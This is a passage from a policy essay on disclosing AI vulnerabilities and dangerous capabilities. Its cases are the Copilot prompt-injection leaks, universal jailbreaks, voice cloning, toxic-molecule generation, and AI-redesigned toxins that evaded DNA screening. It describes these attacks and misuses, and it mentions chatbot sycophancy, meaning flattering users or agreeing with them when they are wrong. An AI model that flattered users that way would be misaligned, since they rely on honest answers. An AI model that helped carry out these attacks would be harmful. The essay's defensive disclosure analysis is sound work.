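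Still, an AI fix should not have to eliminate a whole class of attack, because CVD has only ever required fixing one flaw at a time. PaperView's patch removes one memory error, and its programmers may make another next year. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak meets the same standard because it closed the route that Aim had reported. But a report about a filtered prompt can be more useful to attackers than the PaperView report, because they may only need to reword the prompt instead of finding a new bug.

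### The 2022 warning

Lohn and Hoffman foresaw much of this in *Securing AI* (2022), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They listed four ways flaws in machine learning tend to differ from ordinary software vulnerabilities. One concerns models customised for each user, another concerns the limited practical value of published attacks, and the other two concern fixes.

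The first difference is that AI flaws are harder to patch. Lohn and Hoffman's main example was the adversarial image, which is altered to fool a classifier. In one competition to make classifiers resistant to such images, the winning entry lowered accuracy from 79% to 62% and needed additional training on more than a billion images. The altered images still fooled it more than half the time. Lohn and Hoffman also described a bug in GPT-3 that OpenAI noticed but did not consider critical enough to justify retraining the model, at an estimated $4.6 million. These figures describe the systems of that period and don't show what a repair costs or achieves now.

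The second difference is that many systems stay vulnerable after the vendor learns of the problem. There may be no complete fix, or the fix may cost too much or make the product noticeably worse. Defending a model against one attack can also expose it to another. In Lohn and Hoffman's example, a defence against images altered to hide a tank might make it easier to alter an image so that the model detects a tank where there is none. They compared unfixed models to old versions of Windows that people keep using at their own risk after Microsoft has stopped supporting them.

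This second difference complicates disclosure. Lohn and Hoffman noted that the British government does not disclose vulnerabilities in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", since fixing a single hole in it brings no security benefit. If people applied the same reasoning to AI, they would not disclose vulnerabilities in many AI systems, and the users of those systems would not know the risk. Lohn and Hoffman therefore wanted disclosures to reach users and their security teams as well as vendors, and to include ways of reducing the risk when no patch exists.

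For prompt injection, recent evidence supports both differences. David C's analysis closely matches the first, although Lohn and Hoffman wrote before the term existed. Gruss likewise told Goldman that a lasting solution would need a fundamental redesign, because AI agents process trusted and untrusted material together. As for the second, Copilot had another serious data leak a year after EchoLeak. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that the security firm Varonis had combined three bugs in Copilot's search function into an attack called SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which could steal emails and files after a single click. Repeated leaks in one product are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because large software products without AI also have new vulnerabilities every year, and some of the bugs in such a chain may lie outside the model.

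Lohn and Hoffman expected responsibility to move from vendors to users, but this has been less true of hosted models. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own, and its customers could not have done so. But customers did have to decide whether to let an assistant read both confidential files and strangers' emails, and that remains their decision after every fix.

### A test for private disclosure

Transluce, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has turned the question of fixes into a rule. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, divides what its evaluators find into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a finding must be reproducible and meet three requirements:

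- People widely agree that it is undesirable, and it is clearly defined.
- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally reports a security vulnerability to the developer first and publishes within 60 days, a month sooner than Project Zero. It will wait longer by mutual agreement if the developer is making a good-faith effort, as Aim did for Microsoft. If other systems might have the same vulnerability, Transluce may warn their developers too.

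Most problems with a model's behaviour fall into the other category, and Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It asks whether a fix is feasible or the problem is an unsolved scientific one, whether the developer is likely to fix it during the embargo, and whether secrecy would make the public safer. Publishing a flaw can help people choose a safer product without helping attackers much.

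Requiring near-term harm would exclude some findings that researchers have sensibly reported in private. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning a model's final layer, yet warning the providers took little effort and led to better defences. Requiring a feasible fix is hard to apply because an outside researcher often cannot tell what is feasible without asking the developer, and asking already gives the developer notice.

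The table applies the three requirements to four findings. Transluce calls universal jailbreaks security vulnerabilities and sycophancy a behavioural flaw; the other judgements follow from its definitions. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block, and a universal one works for many kinds of forbidden request. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong.

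| Finding | Widely agreed fault? | Useful to attackers soon? | Specific, feasible fix? | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the reported route | Private report, then publication |
| Universal jailbreak of a hosted model | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Private report, with some details withheld afterwards |
| Sycophancy in a chatbot | Yes, though hard to define exactly | Rarely | Often unclear | Case by case |
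| A method of imitating any person's voice | No, since it works as intended | Yes | No | Neither category fits |

The universal jailbreak is the doubtful case because a developer can block the reported wording, but the model may still respond to a variation on it. Under Transluce's definition, it counts as a security vulnerability if a fix only has to stop the known attack, but it may not if the fix has to remove the underlying weakness. Transluce decides by severity, treating the few safeguard failures that could help with biological or cyber attacks as security vulnerabilities.

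The first half of coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), telling the developer privately, is reasonable for jailbreaks. The finder should do so because even a partial fix is worth having before strangers learn of the jailbreak, although AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that researchers outside bug bounty programmes have no safe way to do it. The second half, publishing everything once the embargo ends, is much harder to justify when a small change might make the attack work again. Transluce allows for this by letting its staff withhold some of the attack inputs, or any details that would mainly benefit malicious actors. It mentions the second exception especially for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Their developers can release a corrected version but cannot recall existing copies.

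An embargo on a sycophancy finding does little to protect users, because a sycophantic chatbot misleads them without any attacker's help. Keeping the finding secret for 60 days mainly leaves them uninformed. A developer might still deserve a few days to check the result.

The test does not apply to voice imitation, because there is no defect for anyone to correct. This is true even though a fraudster could use the method immediately, which would normally be a reason to warn someone in private.

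## Who can be told when no company owns the problem?

Someone who discovers a method of imitating voices may still want to warn somebody before publishing it. The researcher who found the flaw in PaperView knew to write to the program's vendor. But the weakness behind a finding about a dangerous capability usually lies in people's habits, an institution's procedures or human biology, none of which has a security contact.

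### A call from the chief executive

Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used generated speech to imitate a company's chief executive over the telephone. The trick works because people treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking. Shevlane and Dafoe put "vulnerability" in quotation marks here because this habit is useful. PaperView's users lost nothing when the memory bug was fixed, but office work would be slow and unpleasant if nobody trusted a colleague's voice.

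They distinguish digital, physical and social systems, and argue that digital ones are generally the easiest to patch at scale. AI tends to cause problems in social systems because it automates tasks that normally require a person. A program that talks or writes like a person can take a person's place on the telephone, in email, on social media or in online banking. Computer security has a similar problem, since persuading people to choose safe passwords is harder than correcting a line of code.

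Several groups could each do something about voice fraud. Telephone networks could look for synthetic speech, banks could delay unusual transfers, and companies that sell voice software could check that the person being imitated has agreed to it. The nearest thing to a patch is a rule that an employee who gets an urgent request for money from an executive must call back on a known number. The rule works however good the imitation is, but every company has to adopt it separately. The discoverer cannot warn every finance department in the world in confidence, because telling that many people amounts to publishing.

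Some researchers responded to similar worries about generated text by suggesting that the field simply "warn society". Shevlane and Dafoe object that constant suspicion is a burden, and that people who learn to distrust what they read may also stop believing true things. A warning with a specific procedure, such as ringing the caller back, seems much less open to this objection than a general warning to be careful.

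Detection helps only partly, because most calls are genuine and false alarms can far outnumber real ones, even if attackers never get hold of the detector. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and that a detector catches 99% of the fakes but also flags 1% of genuine calls. A million calls include 100 fakes. The detector catches 99 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Now suppose that a bank runs the same detector only on calls asking for a large transfer to a new account, a step the fraudster has to go through, and that one such call in 50 is fake. In 10,000 of these calls, the detector catches 198 of the 200 fakes and raises 98 false alarms, so about two alarms in three are real.

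### Forty thousand molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to search for new drugs. It had to prepare a conference talk on how someone might misuse drug-discovery software. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, runs the conference, which covers new technology. The researchers tested the idea by directing a model to propose toxic molecules. According to Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), it proposed 40,000 in under six hours. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022.

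The molecules were computer predictions, and people disagree about how much they would help an attacker. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) calls the spectre of AI inventing chemical weapons "unreasonable" and notes that the world already has plenty of such weapons. This is a fair point about the number of molecules, because an attacker needs only one that works and can already read about several. It is less reassuring if inspectors would find a new substance harder to recognise. Either way, the researchers had to decide whom to tell before anyone could settle how serious the danger was.

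The researchers had developed the model themselves, so they had no separate vendor to warn and could restrict only their own copy. Other drug-discovery companies had similar software. Hasnain, in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, quotes the paper's description of their company as "one very small company in a universe of many hundreds". Those other companies could have tightened access to their models, but the researchers would first have had to find them all, and a single careless recipient could have passed the idea on.

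Companies that make chemicals to order could have refused to produce the molecules, but they would have needed to know which ones to refuse, and circulating a list of 40,000 suspected poisons among hundreds of firms would have been very risky. Governments and the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons were better recipients. The researchers had already told some defenders, because the audience at Spiez had come to discuss this kind of threat. Nobody in that audience could write a patch, but they could watch for misuse, think about regulation and talk to the industry.

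King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presents the paper as a "wake-up call" to drug-discovery companies. The researchers could not have identified most of these companies in advance, so publication was a reasonable way to reach them. An account of the experiment could warn them without including the molecules. But attackers who had never thought of the idea could read about it on the same day as the defenders.

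### Redesigned toxins

Eighteen months later, a team at Microsoft found a problem that looked similar and handled it differently. A biologist who wants to study a protein usually orders DNA that encodes it from a company that makes DNA to order. Some proteins, such as ricin, are poisons, so many of these companies use screening software that compares each order with known toxins and pathogens and flags anything too similar.

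In the autumn of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxin so that screening software no longer recognised it. The tools rewrote the protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape, as one might paraphrase a sentence. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* names two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, that agreed to test the redesigned versions of ricin, and their screening did not detect them. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, tested 10,000 versions himself, and The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that his software caught almost none of them.

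Horvitz had written up the result for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. A White House biosecurity official who read the paper there told him he probably didn't want to distribute it. From then on the team treated the finding as a zero-day. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and set up a small emergency response group like those software companies use for serious vulnerabilities.

The group's rule was to include anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because they were already close enough to the problem. Beal told Microsoft that it was pointless to put up a door behind people who had already come in. The rule applies Shevlane and Dafoe's question about who would have the knowledge anyway to drawing up an embargo list.

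Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening programs had a patch within a week or two. But that patch dealt with ricin, and the group did not know whether it would catch other redesigned proteins. They extended the test to 72 proteins, 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins, and produced roughly 70,000 redesigned versions. They then estimated by computer which versions were most likely to keep their original function, because it matters little if a program misses a harmless one.

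| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned ricin | Almost none of 10,000 versions flagged by Beal's software | Detected, after the first patch |
| Versions of all 72 proteins most likely to work | Results varied by program, and some flagged "barely anything" | Almost all flagged |

None of the redesigned toxins has ever been made, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. Making them to find out could have increased the danger that the work was meant to reduce.

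### Two years of embargo

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the confidential work took ten months. In about July 2024, the group gave details of the vulnerability and the patch to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries that agree on screening practices. A preliminary paper came out in December 2024 and the final one in *Science* on 2 October 2025. Compared with the 79 days PaperView's researcher took from report to publication, this group took almost two years, and Wittmann said most of that time went on deciding what to publish.

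Some experts told them that nobody could build defences without the full data, and others that the data should never leave the group. They kept the first manuscript vague because a scientist who could reproduce the result could also misuse it, and *Science* rejected it because it was too vague to reproduce. PaperView's researcher did not face this conflict, because by the time anyone reproduced her exploit, the patch had made it nearly useless. A patched screening program, however, still misses some sequences, and as long as it does, a list showing which redesigned toxins got through would remain useful to an attacker.

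The solution was to publish the paper and restrict access to the sensitive material. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, keeps the redesigned sequences, the screening results and the code in separate tiers. Researchers who request access must give their identity, affiliation and reason, and a committee reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality requirement, and those refused are told why. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system indefinitely, with provisions for releasing material if the risk declines.

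Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said on the podcast that this made the paper more informative. She said the final version contains much more than the preliminary one because the group checked whether each item of data would help someone do harm. Scientists who had read vaguer warnings about AI and biology also told her that they found the concrete evidence more convincing.

### Why this warning had somewhere to go

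The *Science* case is the better model for disclosure, but it worked for reasons that don't apply to most capability findings. The danger came from biology and from AI tools that anyone could download, neither of which has a vendor. But an attacker would also have had to get past the screening software, which does have vendors, and they could change it. The group's capability finding therefore included a software vulnerability, and the group disclosed that vulnerability.

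This was possible because a protein designed on a computer can't poison anyone until somebody makes it. Horvitz, in *The Paraphrase Project*, calls DNA synthesis a "choke point" for that reason. The companies that synthesize DNA see both what a customer orders and who the customer is. There were few enough of them to contact, and although they compete, they already had an association for discussing threats. Fixing the software also cost little compared with developing an antidote to every toxin.

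A warning is also easier to keep secret when fewer people receive it. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients, 33% with 40, and 95% with 300. The group told the consortium's 40 or so members only after a patch existed, when a leak would have done less damage. Urbina and his colleagues would have had no patch to offer and hundreds of companies to tell.

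In practice, however, DNA companies are a weaker chokepoint than they appear on paper. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered parts of a dangerous virus's genome. Of 38 DNA companies, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test. Better recognition of redesigned proteins does little good if companies also ship recognisable material to fictitious customers. Some laboratories can also make DNA on their own machines. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans of Twist Bioscience notes that American policy encourages equipment-makers to screen their customers for this reason.

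There are also few defenders. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. That makes the right people easy to find, but leaves few to respond when several warnings arrive at once.

The fix may not last. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave the four patched programs a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two did well without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. The researchers conclude that patched software works against the design tools now in wide use, partly because separate laboratory experiments on harmless proteins suggest that those tools struggle to make a protein that both works and escapes detection. They expect the protection to weaken as the tools improve. They want software that predicts what a protein does instead of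 checking what it resembles, but none is ready for use. The team includes employees of companies that make the screening programs, so an independent replication would be useful. Diggans would like the original study repeated every six months.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

Horvitz knew people in the White House and could reach the chief executives of DNA companies. A doctoral student who made the same discovery would probably have had neither advantage. A June 2024 proposal, Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities (CDDC), would give such a student somewhere to report. A dual-use capability can do either good or harm. CDDC draws on interviews with 66 experts and adapts CVD by replacing the vendor with a larger set of organisations.

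Disclosure involves three roles. Finders discover the capability, and may be the AI developer's own staff, contracted evaluators, independent researchers or government scientists. A coordinator, preferably in the US government, receives their reports, judges which are serious and passes those on to defenders, who respond to the danger. Defenders include government agencies, AI companies, the owners of large computing centres, and specialised businesses such as DNA companies. The coordinator's main job is to know which defenders should hear about each danger, so that the finder doesn't have to.

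CDDC illustrates the process with an invented case. An AI company discovers partway through training that its model has become very good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in the computers that run power grids and similar infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which informs CISA, the American civilian agency for cyber defence. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens its own security to prevent theft of the model. Over the following months, government agencies and the company use the model to find infrastructure vulnerabilities and get them patched. A year later, a hostile country builds an equally capable model and attacks, but achieves very little.

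The scenario is plausible, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of a model that finds software vulnerabilities, has since followed part of it. But it is also the most favourable case one could choose, because the capability can find the same holes it would exploit, and each hole is in software that somebody can patch. CDDC's other scenario concerns improvements to a freely available biological design tool that make it more useful for designing pathogens. In that case, defenders can only follow developments and prepare countermeasures gradually. CDDC acknowledges that early warning prevents harm only if attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get hold of it. Since anyone can download the design tool, early warning would prevent harm only if attackers didn't know about the capability.

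In 2024 the people behind the proposal found four gaps in the existing arrangements.

| Gap | What was missing | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Reliable tests, and agreement on which capabilities are dangerous | Money for government scientists to test models or audit companies' tests |
| Reporting | A clear place to report, and protection for those who do | A legally protected channel and standard forms |
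| Coordination | A government body with the task and the staff to pass reports on | A coordinator appointed by Congress |
| Defence | An owner for each kind of risk, especially new ones such as AI systems that deceive people | A lead agency for each kind |

Part of the reporting gap is legal, because confirming that a model has a dangerous capability may itself be illegal. A researcher who suspects that a model can reveal nuclear secrets may break the law by receiving the answer. Confirming that a model can design an illegal drug might require making the drug. Software researchers have faced legal threats too, but they can usually demonstrate a bug harmlessly, for example by using it to open the calculator on a test machine.

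### What exists now

When CDDC appeared, an executive order of October 2023 required companies to report certain test results on their most powerful models to the Department of Commerce. This was the American government's only compulsory reporting channel, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The department's AI Safety Institute, which CDDC proposed expanding, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Its job is to be the industry's main government contact for testing. Companies can work with it voluntarily, which is useful but doesn't replace a duty to report.

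AI companies can also warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. CDDC had found that such companies hesitated to share test results because they feared losing trade secrets and were unsure whether competition law allowed it. The agreement gives them a firmer basis for warning each other privately.

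This arrangement suits a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, because each member can add a filter. It suits voice fraud much less well. Members could restrict their own voice products, but someone else would still have to tell banks and telephone networks about the problem. A company like Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is also outside the group. The DNA consortium succeeded as a recipient because its members ran the defence, whereas the Forum's members mostly build the technology that others have to defend against.

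Biology has the most developed arrangements. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that the UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have put forward guidance or legislation on screening DNA orders. Under the American framework of 2024, federal research funds would go only to DNA companies that screened. Diggans said in the podcast that the government was rewriting it. Alexanian wants IBBIS to help build a standing route by which AI developers can, before a paper comes out, warn the people who must respond. This route would be narrower than CDDC, but the people receiving reports would know what to do with them.

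### Objections to a capability coordinator

Many of the experts interviewed for CDDC said that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. The proposal takes its definition from the 2023 executive order, which refers to "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk". A company's lawyers could read this as covering almost every model or almost none, so nervous lawyers would flood the coordinator with trivial reports while confident ones would send nothing. A list of specific test results that trigger a report would be easier to follow, but it would miss dangers nobody thought to test for. Vague definitions are a reason not to make reporting compulsory too soon. They are less of a problem for a voluntary channel, since Horvitz did not need a definition to see that a redesigned toxin was worth a phone call.

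A more serious difficulty is that nobody has to act on a report. The 90-day deadline that pushes software vendors to act has no equivalent here, because publishing a voice-imitation method would help fraudsters without putting any particular company under pressure. The DNA companies acted quickly because they wanted to, and Diggans said his first reaction to the finding was gratitude. An agency with other priorities might file the report and do nothing. CDDC's lead agencies would at least give each problem an owner, and the proposal lists the lack of deadlines among the existing system's weaknesses. A realistic minimum would be to require the agency to reply by a set date, saying what it will do and why, since requiring a fix would be meaningless where none exists.

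Leaks are the other worry. An effective coordinator would hold descriptions of the most dangerous things AI can do, many of them before any defence was ready, and foreign intelligence services would certainly try to steal them. CDDC therefore requires very strong security. The coordinator could also limit the damage from a leak by holding less information. To find the right defenders, it needs to know what kind of harm is possible and what might stop it, but it rarely needs the code or the data. The finder could keep those and give them directly to the few people preparing a response.

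A government coordinator also has a conflict of interest, because a model that finds vulnerabilities in power grids is as useful to an agency that attacks foreign computers as to one that protects domestic ones. CDDC suggests that the United States could reassure other countries by credibly signaling that it won't turn a reported capability into a weapon, but a researcher in another country might reasonably want a stronger assurance before reporting to the US government. CDDC allows for a coordinator outside government as a fallback. This would avoid the conflict of interest, but the coordinator could only ask the defenders to act.

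## Does a published finding become less dangerous with time?

PaperView's researcher could publish her exploit because it would soon work against hardly anyone. But a fraudster could still use a method for imitating voices ten years after its publication, probably on a cheaper computer. How much a delay in publishing achieves depends largely on whether the finding will become less dangerous with time.

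### How an exploit loses its value

After PaperView releases its patch, the researcher's file stops working on one computer after another as people install the new version. Some people ignore the update but eventually buy a new computer or switch to another program.

None of this happens while the bug is secret, and bugs can stay secret for a long time. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study from the American research institute RAND, analyzes 207 exploits from a private research group, covering 2002 to 2016. The study uses the group, code-named BUSBY, as a stand-in for a government's hackers. The exploits usually took a month or less to write, but the vulnerabilities stayed unknown to the public for an estimated 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about 18 months, while another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

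The average is partly a projection, because some of the vulnerabilities were still secret when the study ended. Ablon also warns that the results apply only to similar collections, and BUSBY may well have preferred bugs it expected to last. Even so, the figures suggest that time alone does little to make a software bug less dangerous, and that the decline begins when somebody reports it.

Even after a patch is released, the danger may rise for a few weeks before it falls. The patch shows attackers which code was faulty, and AI tools can help them write an exploit for it.

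### The last nine per cent

How far the danger falls depends on how many people install the patch. The American agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Organisations have more reason to fix these than almost any others, yet Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the sample covered more than 13,000 organisations, and the typical one had 16 such vulnerabilities to fix, up from 11.

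Qualys, which sells vulnerability-management software, supplied patching data for Verizon's report. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts instances, so one vulnerability on a thousand machines counts a thousand times. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the vulnerability, up from 27% in 2024. The share still open later levelled off at about 9%, or some 47 million instances with no prospect of a fix soon.

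Organisations fixed more instances than in any previous year, but the total had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The number still unfixed after 28 days therefore rose from 31 million to 184 million, even though their share fell from about 45% to 35%. Abbasi concludes that only automated patching can keep up. That conclusion suits a company that sells security software, but the counts don't depend on it.

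Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detection to repair, which seems to contradict Verizon's 43 days. The figures probably differ because an organisation can repair one machine long before it has repaired them all.

Attackers can gain a lot even when only a small share of machines remains unpatched. A ransomware gang that scans the internet for any victim needs only a few of those 47 million openings, whereas a spy targeting one ministry needs that ministry to have left a machine unpatched. CyberScoop reports that attackers used 65% of the 1,500 or more vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue during the previous year. Some of those were new, so the figure doesn't show how often attackers rely on old ones, but it does suggest that a vulnerability can remain useful to them well after it becomes public.

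### From $43,000 to $73

No update can remove a published capability finding from circulation, because readers keep their copies of the paper and remember the idea. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that publishing a model's parameters is also irreversible. Leaving details out of a paper slows replication, but other researchers still learn that the result is possible, which may be enough to persuade them to try.

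Later researchers also build on what earlier ones published, as they did with GPT-2. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who estimates that training the original model cost about $43,000 in 2019. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model that scored higher on a set of 22 tests in about three hours, for $73. Many of his latest improvements came from another public project. The cost had fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Even if OpenAI had never released the full GPT-2, many people could build its equal today.

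Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of such savings. The *access effect* is that reaching a given level of performance costs less over time. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that the same budget pays for a better model each year. Both occur because a dollar buys more computing as hardware improves, and better algorithms get more out of that computing.

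Suppose that only a company with an enormous budget can build a model with some dangerous ability. A few years later a medium-sized company can build one, and eventually an individual can. By then the first company probably has a much better model, unless further improvement has stopped being useful. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period". They want governments and AI companies to use this period to prepare. The leading company could help by using its stronger model for defence, for instance to find software vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models do.

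This works badly where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one had designed. The critical period can also be very short, because some hazardous models never needed a large budget. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3. Many competitors of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals could probably have run its experiment with toxic molecules the same week.

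### How fast do the costs fall?

Someone who wants to copy a capability has to train a model or wait for a comparable open-weight one, then pay to run it. Estimates of how fast these costs fall vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

Two of them concern training. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, surveys estimates of how quickly the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the models that set a new low for the computing used to reach each level of ability.

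Two other papers measure the cost of using a model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running models on science, mathematics and programming tests, and how the cost of reaching a given score changed. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index for the whole market, adjusted for quality as statisticians adjust computer prices.

| What someone pays for | Estimated fall per year | Source |
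|---|---|---|
| Computing to train a model to a given level | Tenfold as a best guess, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 | Epoch AI |
| The same | About 60-fold | MIRI |
| Running a model that reaches a given test score | Five- to tenfold | Gundlach and colleagues |
| A given quality of model, per unit of text | About 40%, or 1.7-fold | Zhu |

An attacker can choose the cheapest model that can do the task, so Gundlach's estimate is more relevant here than a market average. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives roughly the same rate. At the faster end of the estimated range, a task that cost $50,000 when a model could first do it would cost $500 two years later.

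There are reasons to expect less. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, and the data did not show that completing a whole task had become cheaper. Some models may have been trained on the test questions, which would make a cheap model look more capable than it is. Epoch AI adds that small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle, so they may do worse on real work than their scores suggest.

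The training estimates are even less certain. Among those surveyed in Epoch AI's essay, the error bars extend from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. Some of the largest savings may also appear only in very large training runs, so someone with a small budget may save less than the average. Other savings depend on having a better model to learn from. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities and needed only 3% of the computing. Once one group has released a capable model, others may therefore be able to produce a similar one for much less than the first group spent.

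The newest capabilities are a partial exception, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the best available models were becoming 3 to 18 times more expensive to run each year. A capability that first appears in one of these models may be too expensive for most attackers at first, which would lengthen the critical period.

What follows assumes a threefold yearly fall, which is moderate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 3 times a year and hardware about 1.3 times, for a combined improvement of almost 4 times. The hardware figure may now be too low, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports 49% a year since 2023. For running costs, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a factor of 3.22 for algorithms, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, but concedes that the evidence comes from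 few models over a short time.

All these figures are about computing. A poisoner also needs chemicals, equipment and skill, and their cost doesn't fall by a factor of three every year. Pilz and colleagues therefore suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders once the knowledge has spread.

### What a year's delay achieves

The following model is only illustrative. In it, an exploit loses half its value every three months after the patch, so a share of 0.5^(*t*/3) remains after *t* months. The model also sets the initial cost of copying a capability at $1 million and reduces it threefold a year, to $1,000,000 / 3ⁿ after *n* years. The third column of the table changes one assumption, leaving 9% of machines permanently unpatched, as Abbasi's figures suggest.

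| Time elapsed | Exploit's value if everyone eventually patches | Exploit's value if 9% never do | Cost of copying the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| 6 months | 25% | 32% | $577,000 |
| 1 year | 6% | 15% | $333,000 |
| 2 years | 0.4% | 9% | $111,000 |
| 3 years | Almost nothing | 9% | $37,000 |

After about 2.7 years, copying the capability costs less than the $50,000 of computing that the Brown students used for their GPT-2. The cost would reach that level in 1.3 years if it fell tenfold a year, and in 4.3 years if it only halved each year.

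A software embargo normally ends once there is a patch, after which the exploit loses value. But when researchers withhold a capability finding for a year and then publish it, the method works as well as it did before and costs a third as much to copy, so more people can use it on the day it comes out.

Waiting can still prevent harm. In a second invented example, a new fraud method causes 10 units of harm a month once it is public. Banks can cut that to 5 after a year of work, which starts when they hear about the method. If the researchers publish at once, the harm is 120 units in the first year and 60 in each of the next two, or 240 over three years. The table compares that with waiting.

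| Decision | Harm over three years if nobody else publishes | Harm if another group publishes after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 240 | 240 |
| Wait a year and tell nobody | 180 | 225 |
| Wait a year while the banks prepare | 120 | 210 |

Waiting in silence saves 60 units if nobody else publishes, but only because everything happens a year later. The banks still go through a year without protection. Warning them privately doubles the saving. Silence saves only 15 units if another group publishes after three months, and nothing if that group publishes the next day.

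Delaying publication of a capability finding therefore reduces harm only if nobody else publishes first or defenders use the time, and it helps most when both are true. The delay in releasing GPT-2 did poorly on both counts, because the Brown students published first and OpenAI's partners were mostly measuring the problem.

The example also favours waiting because it ignores any good the research would do and assumes that a private warning would set as many people to work on the defence as publication would. The second assumption is probably wrong for a problem like voice fraud, where the researcher doesn't know most of the people who could help.

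### Exceptions on both sides

Some capability findings lose their importance. The redesigned toxins are a fairly good example, because patched screening software now catches nearly all the versions most likely to work. But the protein design tools are still available, and as they improve, the danger could return even if no one publishes a new way to evade the software. PaperView's bug, by contrast, will not come back merely because computers get faster.

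GPT-2 lost its importance because better models replaced it. Nobody who wanted to mass-produce fake news would choose it now, and publishing it for the first time today would make almost no difference. But the misuse that OpenAI worried about in 2019 has not become any harder, because later models from the same line of research write much better.

Software has exceptions too. Ablon classes some vulnerabilities as "immortal" and advises people on the attacking side to consider them for their operations. She advises defenders to examine old versions of code that are still in heavy use, for example in industrial control systems.

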